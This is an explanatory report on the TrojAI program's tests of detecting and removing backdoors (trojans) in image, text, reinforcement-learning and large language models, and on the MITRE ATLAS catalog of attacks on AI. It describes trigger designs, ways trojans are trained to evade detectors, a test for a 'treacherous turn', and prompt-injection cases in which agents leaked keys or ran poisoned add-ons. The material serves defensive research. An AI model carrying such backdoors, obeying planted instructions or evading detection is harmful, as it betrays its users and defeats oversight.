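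Large language models make up 1 percent of the models but take up a quarter of the storage. The biggest have 9 billion parameters, while some cybersecurity models have a few small layers. The three language-model rounds had 23, 24 and 147 models, counting both public and hidden models.

In the round with 12 hidden models, a detector could judge every model correctly and still have a true error rate as high as 22 percent, by the same 95 percent confidence calculation used for the vehicle detector. In the round with 136, a perfect score would lower that limit to about 2 percent. Both limits assume that future models resemble the ones in the test, but a real attacker has no reason to copy the test team's methods.

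The test team preferred to train each model from random starting weights, which makes the models very different from one another. It could not afford to do this for large language models, so it took existing public models and trained them a little further. The resulting weights stay close to the originals, which makes detection considerably easier for anyone who has the original model, because a detector can look for anything odd in the difference between the two. A buyer can't make this comparison if the vendor trained the model from scratch.

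The test team also tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors wouldn't mistake poor training or adversarial examples for trojans. Reese and colleagues say both problems continued to affect the results. For the first language-model round, every trigger in a trojaned model had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The team trained 209 models for that round and used 24. Across ten of the rounds, it left 28,235 models unused because they missed the requirements or weren't needed.

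This selection made the tests cleaner but narrower. An attacker who can present a trigger many times may be satisfied with a trojan that works one time in three, but the official rounds mostly left out such trojans. The Software Engineering Institute therefore tested detectors on some of the rejected models.

### Kinds of trigger

In the early image rounds, the trigger was usually a patch, a colored polygon somewhere in a picture of a traffic sign. It generally made the model mistake one kind of sign for another, as the yellow square on the stop sign did. Some models had as many as four triggers. The test team also made triggers that worked only on one kind of sign, in a certain position or in a certain color. If a trigger depends on position, a detector that tries the right polygon in the wrong part of the image will not set it off.

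Other image triggers changed the color of the whole picture, as a sepia filter does. Many detection methods search for a small patch that strongly affects the model's answer, but a color filter has no such patch.

Object-detection models draw a box around each object they find and label it, so a trigger can delete a box, move it or add one where there is nothing, as well as change a label. In one example, a model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. For surveillance, a missing box is probably worse than a wrong label, because an analyst has no detection to review.

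In text, the trigger was a word or short phrase. Readers may notice an odd combination of words, which rarely appears by accident, more than a common idiom, which innocent users will sometimes set off. The first large-language-model round paired fixed phrases with fixed responses, which made detection too easy. A model given the first word of a trigger would often complete the phrase.

The test team then kept the fixed trigger phrases but trained models to respond with a change in behavior instead of set words. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. It could write new advertisements to suit the question, so a detector could not rely on searching for a known sentence.

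A trigger can also be a concept, such as the topic of computer science. Keltin Grimes of the Software Engineering Institute and his colleagues made trojans with such triggers, which can cause a model to drop its safety restrictions. No particular word has to appear, so searching for a suspicious phrase would not be enough. The TrojAI language-model rounds that Reese and colleagues describe used specific words and phrases, so a detector's success in them is weak evidence that it could find a concept trigger.

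In the cybersecurity rounds, the models did tasks such as classifying files or network traffic as harmless or malicious. Their triggers were particular combinations of file properties or bytes. In several of these rounds, the test team checked that a working file or data packet could contain the trigger, since an attacker could not use it otherwise.

The reinforcement-learning triggers became more realistic over time. In the first of these rounds, a simulated agent crosses a grid and avoids squares of lava on its way to a goal. The trigger, a distortion of the agent's view, makes it walk into the lava. To use this trigger in the real world, an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between a sensor and the model. The trigger in the next round was a cross made of five lava squares, which the agent could encounter in its world.

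By October 2024, the trigger could be the movement of other agents. A simulated vehicle drives toward a target and avoids an obstacle while other objects wander around it. If these objects begin to flank or tail the vehicle in a particular way, it heads for the obstacle. An attacker could therefore activate the trojan just by moving near the vehicle, without touching it or its sensors.

In a side project, the evaluation team tested whether AI agents would learn a "treacherous turn" without having it planted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The team built simple simulated worlds that rewarded such behavior, but no agent learned it during training. TrojAI therefore produced no natural treacherous turn on which to test a detector, though the team could easily plant similar behavior. The agents and their worlds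 were too simple for the result to reveal much about advanced AI.

### Scoring a detector

TrojAI first scored the detectors' probabilities with cross-entropy. The score for each model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer, and the final score is the average over all models. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, 0.345.

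Suppose a detector gives a clean model a trojan probability of 0.6. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.4, and the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the detector gives 0.99 instead, the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. A buyer who rejects every model above 0.5 would wrongly reject this one in both cases, but the loss is five times as large for the more confident answer.

Penalizing overconfidence helps a buyer know how much to trust a verdict, but it also let teams improve their scores without detecting trojans any better. For example, a detector that is right about 90 models out of 100 and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 0.47, which misses the target. If the team caps its confidence at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.33 and the detector meets the target with the same verdicts. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent considerable time adjusting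 them.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main detection score. This is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a detector might give three clean models 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and three trojaned models 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The trojaned model has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Capping or rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the score as long as their order stays the same.

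A buyer also needs a threshold for rejecting a model, which ROC-AUC does not provide. The best threshold depends partly on how common trojans are. If a detector flags 90 percent of trojaned models and 5 percent of clean ones, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct in a test set where half the models have trojans. If only one in 1,000 models on the market had a trojan, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct, and a buyer who trusted them would reject more than 50 clean models for every trojaned one.

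### Scoring a repair

In a mitigation round, a team's software receives a model that isn't labeled as clean or trojaned. NIST may also supply sample inputs. The software returns a repaired model, sometimes with a filter for incoming data, and NIST tests the result on clean and triggered inputs.

The main score, Fidelity, combines the reduction in the attack success rate with the share of ordinary performance that the model keeps:

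Fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before] × [accuracy after ÷ accuracy before]

For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.96 to 0.24 and lowers the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.57. The repair has removed 75 percent of the attack's success and kept 95 percent of the exam score, so its Fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. If the model was already clean, the first factor is 1, and Fidelity depends only on how much performance the model keeps.

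Repaired models with similar Fidelity scores can have different faults. A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.43 would have nearly the same Fidelity, 0.72. An agency might reject the first model because the trojan still works about one time in four, and the second because it is much less capable than before the repair.

Fidelity scores are also too high for repairs that ruin a language model. MMLU questions have four options, so a model with no remaining knowledge can still score about 0.25 by guessing. If it scored 0.60 before the repair, and the repair also removed the trojan, its Fidelity would be about 0.42. The leaderboard listed attack success and MMLU in separate columns, which are more useful to a buyer than Fidelity.

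## What did the TrojAI tests find?

The best TrojAI detectors could usually tell trojaned models from clean ones when the models were fairly small. On language models, the best detectors scored perfectly in April 2024 but did little better than guessing in October. Teams could weaken trojans, but nobody found a repair that would let a buyer be sure a model was clean.

Most detectors used either weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's parameters, or trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the trojan.

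### Weight analysis

Training a trojan into a model changes its weights, sometimes in a simple pattern. Suppose a classifier is trained to label any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Its last layer has one row of weights for each class. The speed-limit row must respond both to real speed limit signs and to any other sign with a yellow square, so it builds up more positive weight than the other rows.

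A team at the University of California San Diego looks for this by adding up each row and applying Dixon's Q-test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the range of the values. If five rows sum to 9, 10, 10, 11 and 24, Q is (24 − 11) ÷ (24 − 9), or 0.87. The usual cutoff for five values is 0.71 at 95 percent confidence, so the row that sums to 24 is suspicious.

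Other trojans leave fainter traces, and most teams let a classifier learn what to look for. The International Computer Science Institute's detector works like this:

1. It calculates statistics for each layer of a model, such as the smallest and largest weights, their average and spread, and measures of the layer's overall structure.
2. It does the same for many models already known to be clean or trojaned.
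3. It trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. It calculates the statistics for a new model, and the classifier returns a probability that the model has a trojan.

The detector is fast because it doesn't have to run the model it is examining. In six of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give times, it examined all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. The seventh, an object-detection round, took about 34 hours.

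Another version skips the statistics and feeds up to 1,000 individual weights into a logistic regression. But two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so a given position in one network need not correspond to the same position in another. Sorting each layer's weights by value avoids this problem. For networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one architecture in a TrojAI image round, however, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. Those networks had probably started from the same public model, so their neurons already lined up and sorting threw away useful information. It would therefore help an examiner to know how the vendor trained the model, but a buyer often can't find out.

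Weight analysis also needs many similar models with reliable labels. When the institute's team kept the data set and trigger fixed, its accuracy fell as the models got larger. A large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, which are harder to spot than the bigger changes a small network needs. The team warned against reading too much into the result, because a larger model also yields more statistics, and a classifier needs more examples to learn from them.

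Even when weight analysis works, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a trojan. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer can't show it to the vendor. An attacker who knows which statistics the analysis uses can also try to make them look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can produce more tangible evidence. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese described it as reverse engineering, in which testers try to cause the bad behavior and treat anything that reliably causes it as a potential trigger.

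For a traffic-sign classifier, a typical search goes as follows:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and choose a target class, such as speed limit signs.
2. Add a random patch to the pictures and run the model on them.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answer, and change the pixels in the direction that favors the target class.
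4. Repeat until the patch reliably turns stop signs into speed limit signs or the search stops making progress.
5. Search other pairs of classes. A patch that is much smaller or more reliable than the others suggests a trojan.

A penalty keeps the patch small, since a big enough patch could simply cover the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. The search therefore tries to minimize

−ln(probability of the target class) + λ × (size of the patch),

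where λ sets how much size matters.

Twenty kinds of sign make 380 ordered pairs to search, so the teams put much of their work into saving time. Purdue University's K-Arm works on one candidate class for a few steps and then chooses again, favoring classes whose patches are shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so classes whose patches shrink slowly at first can still be picked later. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods.

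Object detection was harder because a trigger could affect any of the many boxes a model considers. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes, drops the ones that aren't responding, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

Text poses a different problem because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be adjusted gradually. Trying every possibility is impractical, since BERT, a widely used language model of the time, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces, which makes more than 900 million ordered pairs. Purdue's researchers let the search use a blend of the whole vocabulary and adjust the proportions. One of their methods gradually forces the blend toward a single word. Another, PICCOLO, produces a list of likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.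 PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Most earlier methods failed to detect trojans that need one trigger in a picture and another in the accompanying text. SRI International's team searched for both triggers together and raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

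An attacker can also design a trojan to resist the search. Researchers at Indiana University, who built detectors for TrojAI, developed GRASP, a method for training such trojans. The trojan still works, but GRASP alters how sharply the model's answers change near the trigger, so detectors that search for the trigger by following those changes miss it.

### Scores by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each of the two methods in their chapters on them. A dash means they list none.

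| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text tasks, March–September 2021 (four rounds) | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| Text summary, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, summer 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
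| Grid with lava, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Grid with random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

A buyer who had to choose one detector in advance would generally get worse results than these figures. Each figure is the best of several attempts, and the chapter on trigger inversion lists the rounds in which the method did acceptably well.

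Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this. Trigger inversion has a large lead in only two of the rounds with both scores, and it is well behind in the September 2022 image round. It won in February 2023, when the round mixed several data sets and architectures, so a classifier trained on weight statistics had less of a common pattern to learn. The logistic regression on individual weights scored between 0.51 and 0.56 in that round, after reaching 0.96 in the previous object-detection round, which had one data set and two architectures.

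The final report lists the 1.00 scores for the lava grids under trigger inversion, but SRI's detector did not really invert triggers. It measured how an agent's choices responded to small changes in what it saw. Nearby lava counted strongly against stepping forward for a clean agent, but not for a trojaned one. The detector found this difference without knowing the trigger, and it reached 0.98 in the random grid when SRI ran it there without tuning. A realistic trigger is evidently not always hard to detect, since the best detector reached 0.999 in the October 2024 round, where the trigger was the movement of other vehicles.

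### Language models

Purdue's detector BAIT, which achieved the language-model score of 1.00 in April 2024, looks for the trojan's response instead of its trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer with a fixed sentence of propaganda whenever the trigger appears. The training links the words of that sentence so strongly that the model is likely to complete it when given the first word after an innocent question. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word, over a number of innocent questions. If one word keeps producing the same high-probability continuation, BAIT reports a trojan.

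BAIT ranked first with a perfect score of 1.00. When the test team revised the round, BAIT got a perfect score again on its first attempt, without tuning. SRI also reached 1.00 with a method that looks for sequences a model has memorized unusually well. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the round had only 12 hidden models. If half of them had trojans, a detector that ranked the models at random would have one chance in 924 of placing every trojaned model above every clean one.

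Purdue's researchers also tested BAIT on a larger set of 125 language models, most of which they had made themselves. Three were commercial OpenAI models, whose weights they could not see. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from other uses.

In the October 2024 detection round, by contrast, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, much worse than the 0.69 that a detector gets by always answering 0.5, so they were often confident and wrong. By then the test team had replaced fixed responses with changes in behavior. BAIT depends on a fixed sequence of words, so this change probably explains much of the drop. But nobody has isolated its effect, because the evaluation team left the round out of its detailed analysis, judging the detectors too poor to support reliable conclusions.

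Two methods did very well on trojans with fixed responses, so Reese and colleagues overstate their own results when they conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". But an attacker can choose a kind of response that is harder to detect, so these two methods give a buyer little protection.

### Natural trojans

A detector can also find a trigger that nobody planted, because models learn shortcuts from their training data. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs are standing on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut to fool it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

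Trigger inversion raises many false alarms because it only tests whether a small change reliably produces the wrong answer, and some small changes do this to clean models too. The ODSCAN paper reports patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half the time. Its reconstructions of real trojan triggers were imperfect and often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. No cutoff on the success rate alone could separate the real triggers from the patches that fooled clean models, so ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is in each affected box.

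Purdue's Ex-Ray takes a more general approach, comparing a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs should make a face classifier swap their names. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that has this effect for a pair of classes, then checks whether the suspected trigger uses largely the same neurons. If it does, the trigger is probably an exaggerated natural difference, and Ex-Ray treats the alarm as false. Adding Ex-Ray to one earlier scanner improved accuracy by 17 to 41 percent, and adding it to SRI's scanner improved it by 2 to 15 percent.

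An alarm caused by a natural trojan is false if the buyer wants to know whether the vendor or someone else sabotaged the model, but correct if the buyer wants to know whether an enemy could fool the model in the field. An agency testing the vehicle detector would want to hear about both natural trojans and sabotage, but it would respond to them differently. It might ask the vendor for better training data if it found a natural trojan, and stop buying from the vendor if it found sabotage.

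Natural trojans are also the closest TrojAI came to finding hidden faults that arose on their own, because its simulated agents never learned a treacherous turn without help.

### Had the detectors learned only the test?

The evaluation team checked whether teams had used the leaderboard to tune their detectors to the hidden test models. For the February 2021 image round, it compared scores on the training, test and holdout models. None of the three teams whose scores it charted did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so there was no sign of such tuning.

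Overfitting to the public training models was common. The second, third and fourth entries from a team at Purdue and Rutgers universities did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden sets, and met the target for the round.

The evaluation team also tested detectors from three successive image rounds on models from the other rounds. A December 2020 detector from the ARM team did well on its own round and poorly on the rounds before and after. SRI's February 2021 detector also did poorly on the two earlier rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers detectors worked better on other rounds' models as the program went on, and by February 2021 some of them did well on models from August 2020 and reasonably on those from December. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program. The result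 is encouraging, but it comes from one team on closely related tasks. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting a technique to a new kind of model took the teams considerable work.

These cross-round results are probably a better guide than the leaderboard to how well a detector would work for a buyer, because a vendor's model would not come from any TrojAI round.

### What makes a trojan hard to find

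To learn which features of a model make a good detector fail, the evaluation team trained a decision tree for each detector that met the team's standards. Each tree used a series of yes-or-no questions about how a model was made to reproduce the detector's results. The team then measured how much each feature contributed to the tree's predictions. The table gives some of the larger differences in the detectors' accuracy.

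| Round | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, September 2021 | Trigger is a word: 91% | Trigger is a phrase: 77% |
| Object detection, summer 2022 | Fewer than 4 passes through the training data: 94% | 4 or more passes: 75% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | At least 15 classes: 87% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76% |
| Simulated vehicle, October 2024 | Shallow network: 95% | Deeper network: 84% |

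The architecture and the source of the training data usually made little difference to detection accuracy, which helps a buyer who has to examine many kinds of model. In the September 2022 image round, detectors were more than 20 percent less accurate on trojaned models that had no color-filter trigger. The detectors caught filter triggers more easily than a polygon in one corner, even though a filter has no patch to search for.

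Other patterns changed from round to round. In the February 2023 round, detectors were correct about 72 percent of the time for models that performed best at their ordinary task on triggered images, and 91 percent of the time for the rest. In the previous object-detection round, models that performed better were easier to judge. The evaluation team suggests the results may differ because it measured performance on different sets of images in the two rounds.

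These percentages are less certain than the final report suggests. For the summer 2022 round, for example, it gives the 94 percent figure a margin of error of only 0.7 points. That calculation treats about 10,000 classifications as independent, but they come from 70 detectors that each tested the same 144 models. If a model is unusually hard to classify, many detectors will get it wrong, so the true margin must be wider.

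The tests also cover a tiny part of what an attacker could do. The evaluation team estimated that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it analyzed roughly 300 of them.

### Combining several teams' detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, a combination might do better than any one of them. APL tried this on the first 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10. It took each team's best entry and trained a set of decision trees to combine the entries' probabilities. APL repeatedly trained the combination on four-fifths of a round's models and tested it on the remaining fifth.

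The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds. In the May 2021 text round, for example, the combination's cross-entropy was 0.164, compared with 0.297 for the best single detector. The exception was the August 2020 round, where the combination scored 0.334 and the best single detector 0.324.

Some of this gain may come from correcting the detectors' confidence levels rather than from detecting more trojans. The combining program learned from labeled models in the same hidden set, so it could lower the cross-entropy just by adjusting detectors that were consistently overconfident or underconfident. APL's comparison doesn't include ROC-AUC, which would have helped to separate the two effects. An agency would also need labeled models like the one it was buying to train its own combination.

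APL then used the combined scores to look for what made detection succeed or fail in two of the rounds. Trojaned models with two triggers seemed easier to detect than those with one, perhaps because a detector needs to find only one trigger. APL also found a link between detection results and the test team's use of adversarial examples in training, which the team had not meant to affect the trojans. APL thought it plausible that such training makes trojans harder to find, since an outside experiment had produced a similar result, but it recommended a direct test.

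### Removing a trojan

Some teams tried to block the trigger before it reached the model, for instance by blurring a picture to erase fine detail. Others changed the model itself. Peraton and Indiana University use a method called selective amnesia, in which they retrain a model on randomly labeled data until it loses both the trojan and the ability to do its original task. They then train it on that task again with a small set of clean, correctly labeled examples.

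The best results came from images. SRI's software compares a model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures. It can either reject a suspicious picture or correct the activity so that the model gives the right answer. In the June 2024 image round, rejection scored a Fidelity of 0.79 and correction scored 0.97 in SRI's table of results (0.94 in its text). Removing some of the model's weights scored 0.52. After correction, the attacks worked 7 percent of the time, and the trojaned models kept 96 percent accuracy on clean pictures. The method depends on good reference pictures. In a separate test, attacks worked 18 percent of the time with reference pictures from the right setting and 29 percent with reference pictures from elsewhere.

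Repairs to language models were much less successful. In a copy of the leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the highest Fidelity score is 0.52. After the repair with that score, the attacks still worked 66 percent of the time on average.

The 0.52 is also less impressive because a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. A clean model gets full marks for attack removal whatever the software does, and the leaderboard's averages imply that only about 57 percent of the test models had trojans. One team's entry scored 0.42, slightly worse than making no changes. The entry that cut attack success the most, to about 41 percent, also lowered the average MMLU score to 0.25, which is no better than guessing.

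Reese was somewhat more positive about knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He told SIGNAL Media that it was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers, but gave no figures. Distillation also leaves the buyer with a different, smaller model.

In the final report, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. A repair can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. NIST knew the trigger, so it could measure how often an attack still worked after a repair. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell a repair that left 7 percent of attacks working from one that left 66 percent, and better repair software alone would not change that.

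## What is MITRE ATLAS, and how does an attack get into it?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a free public catalog of ways to attack AI systems. One is planting a trojan, the attack that TrojAI studied. Others include fooling a finished model, stealing one, and tricking an AI assistant into leaking its user's data. MITRE (2023) describes the contents as a mix of observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses.

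### How the catalog works

ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defense linked to the techniques it should counter. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques.

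In its July 2026 data file for ATLAS, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone, about four times as many as ATLAS.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching a model, from reading its weights to using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning the target model or training a copy of it to practice on.

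One technique can serve several tactics. Evade AI Model, for example, means giving a model an input that it gets wrong. Someone who fools a face scanner uses it to get in, and someone who hides malware from an AI virus scanner uses it to avoid detection. In one case study, researchers used it to do damage directly, by making translation services drop sentences.

### A tax fraud in eight steps

In one early case study, criminals fooled a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system. MITRE's 2023 overview puts the losses at over $77 million. The table lists the steps of the attack in the order given in the data file.

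| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Identity Information | Collected personal details and face photographs from a black market |
| 2 | Resource Development | Establish Accounts | Registered in the tax system as the victims |
| 3 | Resource Development | Acquire Infrastructure | Bought phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | Obtain Capabilities | Obtained software for the phones |
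| 5 | Resource Development | Obtain Capabilities | Obtained software that animates photographs |
| 6 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service | Showed the face-recognition service a generated video |
| 7 | Initial Access | Evade AI Model | Passed the identity check |
| 8 | Impact | External Harms | Sent invoices to supposed clients |

Only steps 6 and 7 involve the face-recognition model. The rest is fairly ordinary fraud, so a check on new accounts or odd invoices might have stopped the attack without any improvement to the model. An engineer who tested only the model would miss those opportunities, which is a good reason to record the whole sequence.

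The file's defenses for step 7 include deepfake detection software and attacking one's own system to find out what gets through. The file doesn't give a success rate for either.

### From threat matrix to monthly releases

The project began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. MITRE built it with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The table shows how ATLAS has grown, using counts from MITRE (2021) for the launch, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for September 2025, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* for November 2025, and the data file for July 2026.

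| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

Articles about ATLAS give different numbers of techniques, partly because many repeat old counts. The figure of 84 was correct in November 2025, but by May 2026 the file had 101. Counts also vary depending on whether they include sub-techniques. Including them brings the July total to 178, so any figure around 170 almost certainly does so.

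The number of case studies doubled in ten months. Over the same period, MITRE had help from a group of companies and moved to monthly releases, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks doubled.

That help came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 for its member companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies by May 2026. Much of the new material concerns large language models and AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running programs. The project also built a graph of the links between entries, and MITRE has since published an AI agent that uses the graph to answer questions about ATLAS.

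Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and five banks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. Most of the 16 are better placed to know how people attack AI products than how the most advanced models behave in training.

Who pays for ATLAS is less clear. Cunningham and Dotter don't say whether the companies gave money, staff time or both. In its 2023 overview, MITRE credits its work in general to public-private partnerships and its federally funded centers, but gives no budget for ATLAS. The author's biography in Sundar (2026), a post by the Center's research director, describes a program involving MITRE engineers, private companies and US government organizations. ATLAS therefore probably depends on both federal and private support, in unknown proportions.

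### From report to publication

One of the newest case studies began when Microsoft researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could leak a secret key when it ran automatically on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker only had to leave instructions in a comment that the agent would read. Microsoft told Anthropic privately on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5. Microsoft published its account a month later, and MITRE created the case study on July 31. By then the original attack no longer worked, but the general method may work on other agents.

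Outsiders can propose entries too. MITRE's September 2025 release included a case study that a user had submitted. It also included techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity for attacking AI agents. Secure AI later added new ways to submit techniques, mitigations and case studies.

A case study needs a structured file that names the attacker and the target, gives a date, and assigns a technique and a tactic to each step. The ATLAS website automatically checks an uploaded file against a template, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. This check can catch a missing date but can't establish that the attack happened.

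A person has to judge that, and Cunningham and Dotter don't explain how MITRE's reviewers do it or what evidence they require. The published entries suggest a flexible standard. Most link to a public account of the attack, but an entry on a test by the identity-checking company iProov has no references. The oldest case study describes the attack in the words of the people who carried it out ("We trained a model"), so MITRE seems to have taken its text from them.

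A third entry is based on Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The entry lists the companies as the attackers, and its only reference is Anthropic's own post. Anthropic may well be right, but the entry cites no independent investigation, so it is best read as the accuser's account.

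### Incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 43 newest, which MITRE added from March 2025 onward, 11 are incidents and 32 are exercises. CyberDefenders therefore exaggerates when it calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". One of the 11 incidents is also partly hypothetical, because its steps describe how a buyer could use a deepfake tool on sale to criminals.

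The label seems to depend on the attacker's intentions rather than on the harm. In one case labeled an exercise, a researcher uploaded a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices. Sixteen real users ran it within eight hours, but the researcher used his access only to warn them. In one case labeled an incident, a hacker added instructions to delete users' files to an official Amazon programming tool, but the code failed because of a syntax error. The attacks in at least two other incidents also failed, so an agency that wants to know which attacks do damage has to read the entries.

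Techniques have a separate label for the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "Demonstrated", which broadly means that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized", which broadly means that a real attacker has used it. Users can filter the catalog by grade, so a team with little time can start with the techniques attackers have already used.

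The cases are far from a random sample. Security companies ran roughly 20 of the 32 exercises, and a striking demonstration is good advertising for a company that sells protection. More than half of the 43 cases involve prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read. The case studies can't show whether prompt injection is the most common attack on AI in practice or merely the easiest to demonstrate on a famous product.

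They also cover very little military AI. None of the 43 concerns a US military system. The closest involves malware that Russian state-backed hackers used against Ukraine's security and defense sector, but in that case the attackers used AI to write the malware's commands. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap.

None of the 11 incidents involves a trojan that an attacker trained into a model's weights. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a good trojan stays hidden. One exercise suggests that attackers may not need to change the weights. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid a trigger in the template that formats a conversation before a language model processes it, and the attack worked on 18 models. A TrojAI detector that checks only weights would miss this attack.

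### Sharing incidents

A company that has suffered an attack may not want its name in a public catalog. In its 2023 overview, MITRE said that some reports become public case studies, while others stay within a community that shares protected or anonymized information. MITRE argued that its position between government, industry and universities made it a suitable host. The limits on competition that come with its FFRDC role also make it more suitable.

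The overview described the protected channel as something MITRE was still building and gave no figures on its use. Members of such a channel could learn of attacks that never become public, but outsiders can't tell how many such attacks there are or whether the warnings prevented anything.

The public channel is often slow. For the 11 incidents, the median time between the attack and the creation of its entry was just under seven months. The longest gap was nearly three years, for a set of phishing websites with logos altered to fool an AI detector. Some of the delay comes before MITRE is involved, because victims and researchers take time to find an attack and write about it.

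MITRE can move much faster when an event attracts attention. On February 6, 2026, it created four case studies on the assistant OpenClaw, 3 to 12 days after the exercises they describe. The Center published an investigation of OpenClaw on February 9. Secure AI also produced a first "rapid response" report, meant as a model for investigating new incidents quickly.

### How much does it help a defender?

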